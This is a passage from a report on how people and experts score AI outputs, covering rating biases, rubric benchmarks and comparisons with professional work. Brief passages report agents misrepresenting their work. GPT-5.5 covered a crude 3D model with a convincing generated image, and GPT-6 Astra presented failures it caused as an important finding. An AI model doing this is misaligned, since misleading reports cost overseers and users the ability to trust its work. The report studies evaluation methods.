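The largest recent evidence on presentation comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes and estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning, controlling for the other features and for which models wrote the answers.

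When two answers were otherwise equally likely to win a vote, a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the amount of bold text raised the favoured answer's chance from 50% to about 53%, and a typical difference in length raised it to 52%. These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up when a model always writes in the same style. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

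It is harder to say whether this is bias, because a longer answer may be more complete and headings can help the reader. A typical difference in length raised the longer answer's chance of winning to 59% among short answers, but to just under 52% among long ones, as one would expect if voters mostly wanted enough detail. But bold text had much less influence in conversations of several turns than after a single answer. People may rely less on appearance as they learn more about the content, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

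Statistical adjustment is therefore a doubtful remedy. For 38 models that also had scores on a broad index of capabilities, the correlation between that index and the Compar:IA ranking fell from 0.72 to 0.64 after the full adjustment. The adjustment may have removed real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

If a shop's customers receive plain text, the simplest countermeasure is to show raters plain text too. Length needs more care because cutting every reply to the same size would also remove useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested automated judges with a design that developers can also use on their own raters. Raters compare a reply with a padded version that adds no information, and a complete reply with a shortened one that leaves something out. Raters who prefer the longer text both times may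 be rewarding length itself, while those who reject the padding but prefer the complete reply are judging content.

### Raters who recognise AI text

Some people, unlike Clark and colleagues' participants, have become very good at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired five people who often used language models for writing or editing. The five read 300 articles, half of them written by models, without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

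Four people who didn't use models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. Even among people who often used models for writing, one caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when its text was meant to sound more human, so the ability to spot one model's text may not carry over to newer models.

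Most readers still do poorly at recognizing machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by six models from news written by people. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which even peer reviewers did not do significantly better than chance at judging whether research abstracts were written by a person or a model. These results do not really conflict with those of Russell and colleagues, who deliberately looked for skilled people. They found the first by chance and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds.

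Recognising a machine's style is different from judging its work. Russell and colleagues' readers relied on clues such as the word "crucial" and vaguely optimistic endings, but a reply with both can still apply the right policy. Frequent users might be less impressed by polish and so notice more errors. They might also mark down a correct reply because it sounds like a chatbot. The experiment didn't collect their judgements of quality, so it supports neither prediction.

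It does show that removing names may not hide who wrote an output. This weakness also affects GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI outputs with professionals' work. Developers should still remove names and logos. After scoring, they can ask raters to guess each output's source, then check whether outputs with equal reference scores got lower scores when raters believed a machine wrote them.

Raters who are used to AI may also let a chatbot do the scoring. Russell and colleagues required a paragraph of explanation for each decision, partly to make sure raters read the articles. A chatbot can write that paragraph too, so supervised sessions are a better safeguard when the scores must come from people.

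### Fatigue, speed and order

Good raters can get worse during a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, the students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students also gave the same label in increasingly long runs, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

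Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat timing as the main predictor of agreement. But the early batches had both closer timing and higher agreement, so fatigue could explain much of the pattern. The students were supposed to work independently, but those who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking.

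Whatever the cause, developers should mix the agents' replies in random order so that rater fatigue affects them evenly. If raters finished one agent's replies before starting on the next, fatigue would affect only the later agent's scores. Mixing also prevents the problem in the story experiment, where workers who saw only weak outputs lowered their standards.

When raters compare two outputs, the order on the screen should be random too. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation scoring, did not test whether people favour one position, because raters might remember a pair when they saw it again in reverse. Developers can avoid this memory problem by showing each order to different raters. On Compar:IA, the first model won 49.9% of votes, but the way the data were put together partly guarantees that balance.

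Time limits for raters should be based on the task. In the story experiment, 42% of crowd ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds to read up to 150 words and give four scores. Removing these workers' ratings from one day's data raised the average coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The platform's timer overstated the time spent because workers opened several tasks at once. One worker with a recorded average of six minutes per story had actually spent an average of 22 seconds.

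Speed can identify raters who cannot have read the text, but it is otherwise a poor guide to rating quality. When Zhang and colleagues dropped crowd workers who were too fast or had done fewer than three tasks, agreement hardly changed. The Setswana students worked faster over time, but their speed was unrelated to their agreement. A strict time limit could do harm, since the teachers needed 25% longer for GPT-2's stories than for human ones. Developers can time a few careful raters on real outputs, set a minimum time well below what those raters usually take, and allow plenty of time beyond it.

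### When a task needs experts

Experts are worth their cost when a rater needs knowledge that the rubric and the source documents don't supply. In Freitag and colleagues' translation study, professionals reversed rankings from a mixed group of raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that crowd workers have great difficulty judging whether a summary is useful or repeats itself. The crowd workers who missed errors stated confidently are another reason not to leave judgments of factual accuracy to people who don't know the subject.

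Trained generalists can judge well when the question is narrow and they can find the answer in the text they are given. Liu and colleagues' crowd workers agreed well on whether a given fact appeared in a summary. Hosking and colleagues' workers had an agreement score (AC1) of 0.94 on whether an output refused a request, compared with 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Refusals are rare, which inflates the first figure, but they are also much easier to spot than factual errors.

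One rubric can therefore need different raters for different criteria. A trained generalist with the damage policy open can score all the lamp replies, because the experts have already put the 60-day limit into the remedy criterion. For a summary of a system failure, a generalist can check that the times match the log, but an engineer has to judge whether the stated cause is plausible.

Where it is unclear whether scoring needs experts, generalists and experts can score the same outputs, including many that are fluent but wrong. The developers should then compare the two groups on each criterion. If the generalists miss failures that the experts catch, the experts can first try writing the missing knowledge into the rubric. If the generalists still miss such failures in a second set of outputs, experts should keep scoring that criterion.

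## Benchmarks scored with expert-written criteria

Several large benchmarks use criteria written by experts so that other people, or more often an automated judge, can score thousands of outputs. HealthBench, PaperBench, ResearchRubrics and MKA work this way, but they combine points differently and report very different evidence on agreement.

### Positive and negative points

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models answer health questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each, but they also agreed on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations.

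Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer earns points for content it should include and loses them for content it should avoid. Its score is its net points divided by the total positive points available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to score 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

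Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, kappa is a little under 0.4, which is modest for experts with written criteria. (HealthBench's own paper gives a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, which must come from a stricter measure than the share of matching verdicts.)

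Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% to inconsistent judgement of individual cases. That overstates the inconsistency because their statistical model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. That was the same rate as when there was no uncertainty. A shop would have a similar problem if its test case left out the delivery date, because raters would have to guess whether the claim was valid. Supplying such details should reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

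These figures cover only the consensus criteria. For the search summaries, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the physicians' verdicts don't show how reliably raters can judge those. An average score also hides unreliable answers. The 2025 models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third below their average.

### A tree of requirements

In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, an agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code that reproduces the results. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) explain in *PaperBench* that the rubric for each of the 20 papers took weeks to produce. Two engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors checked and approved it.

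The engineers split each requirement into smaller ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. This produced a tree whose smallest requirements, the leaves, are scored pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Every requirement has a weight relative to its siblings, based on importance rather than difficulty. The score of a requirement above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

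One rubric, for a paper on reinforcement learning, has a branch that runs from "the necessary methods have been implemented" down to details such as sorting rewards into 32 bins. The example below follows that branch and omits the rest of the tree. The weight of 3 for the methods comes from the rubric, but the other weights and all the verdicts are invented.

| Requirement | Scores below it | Score |
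|---|---|---|
| Encoder | two of three equally weighted leaves pass | 0.67 |
| Encoder-decoder network | encoder 0.67, decoder 1 | 0.83 |
| Methods (the model's architecture) | network 0.83, all components present 1 | 0.92 |
| Whole paper | methods 0.92 (weight 3), data and environments 0 (weight 1) | 0.69 |

The failed leaf in the encoder lowers the total score by 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4, or about 6 percentage points. The same leaf could lower it far more if it were placed directly under "whole paper".

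The tree structure keeps many small checks from outweighing a few important ones. One rubric has 1,963 leaves. Of these, 1,815 check whether code ran and only 22 check whether the results match the paper's. If every leaf counted equally, matching the results would be worth about 1% of the score. In a tree, the rubric's writers can give it whatever share they think it deserves.

Starace and colleagues do not report how closely human graders agreed, so the paper gives no direct evidence that two experts would give the same score. Experts graded five replication attempts, and the researchers treated those grades as correct when testing the automated judge. Second opinions would take a lot of expert time, because grading a single attempt can take tens of hours.

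The score also doesn't show whether the pieces work together. An agent gets credit for code that looks right even if it never runs. With the same agent set-up, OpenAI's o1 scored 43% when the judge graded only the code and 24% on the full rubric. Starace and colleagues would like future rubrics to record exactly which requirements depend on which others. They also acknowledge that a paper could have many equally valid rubrics.

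### Two levels or three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers research reports on 101 questions, such as whether social media has done society more good than harm. One expert drafted each question and its criteria, a second sent them back for changes until satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them.

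The 2,593 criteria have weights from −5 to +5. A weight of +4 or +5 marks a mandatory criterion, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks an error severe enough to make the report harmful or invalid. The score follows HealthBench's rule, with each weight multiplied by the verdict. In three-level grading, the verdict is 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. Two-level grading counts "partially satisfied" as 0.

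The two-level version is stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. In an example from the conference version of the paper (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on social media satisfies a criterion worth +5, misses one worth +3, and partly commits a fault worth −4 by making blanket claims about mental health without citations. The three-level score is (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.38. The two-level score is 5 / 8, or 0.63, because a partial fault deducts nothing. A team that wants a strict two-level scale should count partial merits as absent and partial faults as present.

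Merits mattered more across the whole benchmark, so two-level scores were lower. The score of Google's 2025 research agent fell from 0.68 to 0.62, but the ranking of the three agents tested did not change.

Sharma and colleagues prefer two levels to three because automated judges then agreed more closely with the experts. They measured agreement with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each kind of verdict. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that matched the experts') and recall (the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that the judge also gave). Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three.

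The comparison is biased towards two levels. If the levels were equally common, random verdicts would score about 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three, which could account for much of the gap. Sharma and colleagues also do not report how well the experts agreed with each other on either scale. The middle level had no description specific to each criterion, so these results are a poor reason to avoid well-defined middle levels.

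On the two-level scale, adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by one to three points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

Longer reports tended to score somewhat higher for two of the three agents (correlations of 0.24 to 0.28). The scores can't show how much of this reflects useful information rather than coverage of the checklist.

### Why MKA's raters almost always agreed

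*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks based on professional work, such as reviewing a mechanical drawing or assessing which council buildings suit solar panels. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, model answers and rubrics, and a second expert in the same job reviewed each task for realism and accuracy. The rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, and an output's score is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies.

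Three experts independently graded one output for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time (kappa = 0.996), far more often than HealthBench's physicians did.

The main reason is that MKA's criteria are factual checks. Each one specifies the expected value, the allowed margin or the required field, so a rater mostly has to find a number and compare it. "States a refund of $45" is one such check, while "explains the refund clearly" requires judgement. HealthBench's physicians made more of these judgements, and they disagreed in 30% of cases on the criteria about seeking missing context.

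Singh and colleagues also tested only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, about half of the benchmark, to concentrate on substantive requirements. This probably excluded many minor formatting checks, on which raters can more easily disagree.

The researchers also removed redundant checks that good outputs passed. This is unlikely to have raised raw agreement, since raters would presumably have agreed on those passes too. It did keep a reasonable balance of passes and failures, which helps raise kappa. Even so, 99.8% agreement means one disagreement in 500 comparisons, and slips of attention alone might cause more. The test is worth repeating with other raters and an unfiltered set of criteria.

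Factual checks can miss what a client wants, since a slide deck can contain every required figure and still make the recommendation hard to find. The score also ignores the links between criteria, although the experts recorded them for 30% of the criteria. An agent can therefore lose points for a wrong calculation but still earn points for a conclusion that depends on it.

Easy criteria also raise the total. Four older models reliably passed 45% of the criteria, so the headline score excludes those criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73% on all the criteria but 57% on the harder ones.

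### One reply under four scoring rules

Suppose an agent sends this reply to the customer with the damaged lamp: "Sorry for the trouble. Claims like yours close after 30 days, but I will make an exception and refund you in full today." The remedy is right, but the stated limit is wrong and might discourage the customer from making a valid claim next time. A rater could judge it as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
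|---|---|---|
| Offers a refund or a replacement | 5 | met |
| Says when the remedy takes effect | 2 | met |
| Apologises and mentions the damage | 2 | partly met |
| Names the 60-day limit | 1 | not met |
| Makes a false statement about the policy | −4 | met |

HealthBench's rule can use the same weights despite its wider scale, because doubling every weight doesn't change the score. MKA has no negative weights, so the last criterion becomes "makes no false statement about the policy", worth 4 points, and the reply fails it. The PaperBench version also uses the reworded criterion. Its first two criteria form a "remedy" branch with a weight of 2, and the other three form an "explanation" branch with a weight of 1.

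| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: two levels, negative points | (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 | 30% |
| ResearchRubrics: three levels, negative points | (5 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 10 | 40% |
| MKA: two levels, positive points only | (5 + 2) / 14 | 50% |
| PaperBench: two levels, tree | (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 | 67% |

Much of the spread comes from how each rule treats the false statement. It lowers the score by 40 percentage points when the rule subtracts it from the total, but by 29 when the rule turns it into a positive criterion, because the maximum rises from 10 to 14. In the tree, it can lower the score by only 19 points because it shares a branch worth a third of the total. A score of 60% on one benchmark therefore can't be compared with 60% on another, even if the raters would have given identical verdicts.

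None of the four formulas includes a must-pass rule for individual criteria. ResearchRubrics comes closest by labelling some criteria mandatory, but points from optional criteria can still make up for failing a mandatory one. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or only a lack of polish. A team deciding whether to deploy an agent should report failures on mandatory criteria separately.

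### What audits have found

In 2026, researchers audited the criteria themselves for faults. Much of this work concerns HealthBench and its successor for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. Both benchmarks have public criteria, so the number of known faults doesn't show that they are worse than benchmarks with private rubrics.

The most serious problem is missing criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one error, such as a hundredfold overdose, in each of a set of answers to medical questions. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original and altered answers often received the same score under the rubrics of both HealthBench versions and a third benchmark.

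The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the fact that was wrong. In a separate test on hard-to-detect errors, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics increased the share of tied scores from 4% to 39%. An automated judge applied the criteria in these tests. A physician might well notice an overdose that no criterion mentions, but couldn't record it if limited to marking the listed criteria. Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known error types and by checking facts against retrieved sources, although both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

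Some expert-written criteria are wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, and its reviewers flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original criteria, including reversed signs, unfinished sentences and contradictions. In one case, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asked which screenings to get. Two criteria gave 7 points each for content such as diabetes and hearing tests, while others in the same rubric penalised straying from the question.

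Expert-written criteria rarely seem to contradict medical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, used a language model and manual checks to compare the criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 89% had support in a guideline and 3% contradicted one.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five language models to look for faults in the same benchmark. By majority vote, the models found a missing criterion in 89% of conversations and judged that 11% of criteria combined several requirements. These rates are weak evidence because the models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

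Their experiment on bundled criteria is more convincing. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points among them, and had the same judge rescore the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting criteria of the form "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all of the following" raised them by 19. Across the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle changed scores by less than 3 points when one judge graded all the models, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same.

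Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but this can be a mistake for tasks with several acceptable answers. For example, "Offers a refund or a replacement" is an "at least one" criterion. If it were split, a reply that offers a refund would lose half the points for not also offering a replacement. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a bundle may be what its author intended. Developers should split a bundle when its parts deserve separate credit and keep it when the parts are alternatives.

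*Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a more favourable audit of its own rubrics. Auditors asked whether each rubric tested the intended ability, covered the main conditions for success and relied on evidence that the grader could see. They found that the vast majority did. However, a rubric can look complete until someone applies it to real outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of two spreadsheets with the same correct totals. One calculates them with live formulas, while the other has pasted values that won't update. The rubric has no criterion for this difference, so both spreadsheets get the same score.

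Developers can look for such gaps by asking whether an expert would prefer one output over another with the same score. They can also use Farrow and colleagues' method, which is to add one serious error, such as the wrong refund amount, to each high-scoring reply and check whether its score falls.

Outsiders can do this only if they can see the criteria. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks of various kinds. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But if a benchmark publishes everything, developers may train models on its tasks, deliberately or not. MKA keeps its 200 scored tasks private and publishes ten others with their full rubrics. Outsiders can therefore see how its experts write criteria, but they can't check the criteria used for scoring.

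## Expert comparison with a professional's work

Developers can also score outputs without writing criteria. They show an expert the agent's output and ask whether it is better than a professional's work on the same task, or whether the expert would accept it. Like any holistic score, the verdict can reflect merits and faults that nobody foresaw, but developers learn less from it about what to fix.

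An agent's reply can lose the comparison with a professional's work and still pass the acceptance test. Suppose the shop's best employee answers the customer with the damaged lamp by apologising, citing the 60-day limit and offering a refund the same day. An expert would probably prefer this to the agent's reply, which offers a replacement but gives no reason for the decision, yet might still send the agent's reply without changing a word.

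### Turning choices into a scale

A team that compares several agents has to combine many separate choices into one ranking. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each agent a strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Only the ratios matter, so one agent's strength can be fixed at 1.

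Suppose experts compare 60 pairs of replies from agents A and B, and A wins 45. They compare another 60 from B and C, and B wins 40. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so the strengths are 6, 2 and 1. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, although the experts never compared those two directly.

Now the experts do compare A and C, and A wins 48 out of 60, or 80%. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly. A program therefore looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which are about 4.7, 1.8 and 1:

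| Comparison | Observed wins | Wins predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 72% |
| B against C | 67% | 64% |
| A against C | 80% | 83% |

The model assumes that all the agents can be placed on a single scale from worst to best. If experts preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality separated each pair, no set of strengths could fit their choices well.

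Schools use the same approach to mark essays, under the name *comparative judgement*. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory behind it in the 1920s. Teachers read two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a program builds the scale from all their choices. A teacher's severity doesn't distort the scale, because it affects both essays equally, but unusual taste still does.

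The scale shows only which essays are better than others, so schools add some essays whose grades they already know. Developers can likewise add replies that their experts consider barely acceptable. An agent whose replies mostly rank above these is probably good enough to use.

### GDPval's comparisons

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known comparison of AI outputs with professional work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals built each task from real work, and an expert takes about seven hours on average to complete one. The researchers used 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, to compare models.

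The experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. To score outputs, an expert read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. An expert's first judgement of a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at typical wages for the occupations. At that rate, scoring one model would cost about $170,000, although later judgements are presumably quicker.

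Nine comparisons on one task are less informative than one comparison on each of nine tasks, for the reasons given earlier about adding raters. GDPval's results for a single occupation come from 45 comparisons per model but only five tasks, so choosing different tasks could change them considerably.

The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or matched the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A bank that wanted correct spreadsheets might reasonably have chosen GPT-5 despite its lower overall score.

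The experts may also have recognised the models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not edit the text. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Disliking AI-written work, or being impressed by it, could have influenced the experts' choices.

Most of the GPT-5 outputs that lost to the professional's work were still acceptable. Other experts reviewed these losing outputs and rated about 3% as catastrophic, for example because they contained dangerous advice, and another 26% as bad. They judged nearly half to be acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and 23% to be better than it.

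### What 70.8% agreement means

GDPval records each verdict as 0 if the professional's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 1 if the model's was better. The agreement between two experts is then

agreement = the mean of 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

This gives full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one expert calls a tie:

| First expert | Second expert: 0 | Second expert: 0.5 | Second expert: 1 |
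|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both experts picked among the three verdicts at random, all nine cells would be equally likely. Their scores add up to 5, so the average agreement would be 5/9, or about 56%. The experts' actual average was 70.8%, about a third of the way from 56% to perfect agreement.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below the agreement between experts. But the grader was 10 points above the 56% baseline for random choice, while the experts were 15 points above it, so the grader's advantage over random choice was a third smaller.

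The level of agreement expected by chance depends on how often each verdict occurs. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two raters who gave random verdicts at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models. The researchers attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win, but agreement would rise whenever most verdicts went the same way, even if the experts judged no better.

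A chance-corrected coefficient would deal with this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered. This objection is fair for the plain kappas, but weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores.

GDPval's agreement figure of 0.708 is one minus the observed disagreement between experts, which is therefore 0.292. Getting a linearly weighted kappa only requires dividing that disagreement by the amount expected by chance and subtracting the result from one. If chance disagreement is 4/9, as with random choice among three verdicts, kappa is 0.34. Chance disagreement between raters who share the same mix of verdicts can't exceed 0.5 on this scale, so their kappa can't be higher than 0.42.

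That is low for people with 14 years' experience, but even careful experts can reasonably prefer different pieces of work when the two are about equally good. The average over nearly 2,000 comparisons can still be fairly precise, but one expert's verdict on one output is a weak basis for any decision.

The automated grader had no internet access and could run only Python, so it could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks reliably, and the researchers excluded them. It also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to score their own answers higher. OpenAI released the grader as a cheaper option but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

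### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents' work with professionals' work on 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark. Each project includes a client's brief, input files and the work of the professional who completed it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and would be accepted by a reasonable client.

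The researchers first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project. They found that an output could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They therefore had trained raters read the brief, study the professional's work, open the agent's files and choose one of three levels:

1. The agent's work is worse than the professional's, such that a reasonable client would not accept it.
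2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and the client would accept it.
3. It meets the conditions for level 2 and is better overall.

This scale has no obvious place for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable, which was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losses in GDPval. The training helps a little by requiring raters to tolerate small flaws or omissions in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones. Asking raters separately whether the agent's work is acceptable would be clearer.

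Raters have to imagine a client, because no real one judges the agent's work. This role discourages them from following their own taste, but they may not know what clients in an unfamiliar trade will tolerate. Three raters judge each output, and the majority decides. Raters took 11.4 minutes on average, much less than GDPval's experts, partly because many failures were obvious and raters could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. About 36% of outputs were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files.

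The raters agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is almost no evidence that they could recognise acceptable work, because no agent passed more than 2.5% of projects. Two raters who each passed 3% of outputs at random would agree on 94% of them. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve and the decisions become harder.

The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every output that the raters had passed, to catch bad work. They also checked 50 random projects for good work that the raters had wrongly rejected, and found none. With only 50 checks, the true share of wrongly rejected outputs could still be as high as 5.8%. The best agent's pass rate was 2.5%, so its real success rate could have been about 8%. When few outputs pass, the audit of rejected work needs to be larger than the audit of accepted work, because the rejected group is much bigger.

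Acceptance rates also barely separate weak agents. In October 2025, the top agent, Manus, passed six projects, and two others passed five each. The researchers therefore also had raters compare the agents' outputs with each other and judge which was closer to acceptable, or which was better if both were acceptable. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model and set the professionals' score at 1,000, with a 400-point difference corresponding to odds of 10 to 1.

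Manus scored 509, which is 491 points below the professional. That gap implies a 5.6% chance of beating the professional, yet Manus equalled or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects. A single scale fitted to many pairs of agents won't necessarily match every result, and here it overestimated the agents. Developers can use such a scale to rank agents but should measure directly how often the agents' work is acceptable.

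The automation rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. The rate depends on a model's tools and budget as well as the model itself, and all three contributed to the rise to 15.8%. In the original test, generating an output cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved.

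Raters also have to check more carefully when the work looks better. One project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing image, but it had used an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A rater who looked only at the image could have accepted it. The Center for AI Safety still relies on human raters because an automated judge greatly overestimated the newer models' success.

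### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI combined rubrics with the standard it applies to its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and made one attempt without help.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

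Some of the points came from easier items, and some of the faults undermined everything else. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, a conclusion that is wrong however well the agent writes it up. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into one chart that nothing in it was clear.

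The results also depend on which tasks stay in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the test difficult, but the finding of "no acceptable outputs" then applies only to the remaining tasks, not to all of Epoch's work.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. No model had met it in October either. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 82%, which was 17 points above the best average in October. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

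Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Whether an output is acceptable therefore depends on the standard applied. A shop might accept a reply from a trainee that it would reject from a senior employee, so a team should write down whose standard it is using before scoring starts.

### Partial credit and acceptance

A partial score measures how much of the work is right. Acceptance depends on whether anything is wrong enough to stop someone from using it. The relation between the two is far from proportional. Suppose a task has ten requirements, all of them essential, and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability:

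| Share of requirements met | Share of outputs that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An agent can improve from 65% to 82% with little change in how often its work is usable as it stands. A further improvement to 95% then makes most of its outputs usable. In practice, not all requirements are essential and failures tend to occur together, so acceptance rates would usually be higher than in the table. But the pattern helps explain how Epoch could see a large gain in points and none in accepted tasks, and why an acceptance rate can stay close to zero for a long time and then climb fast.

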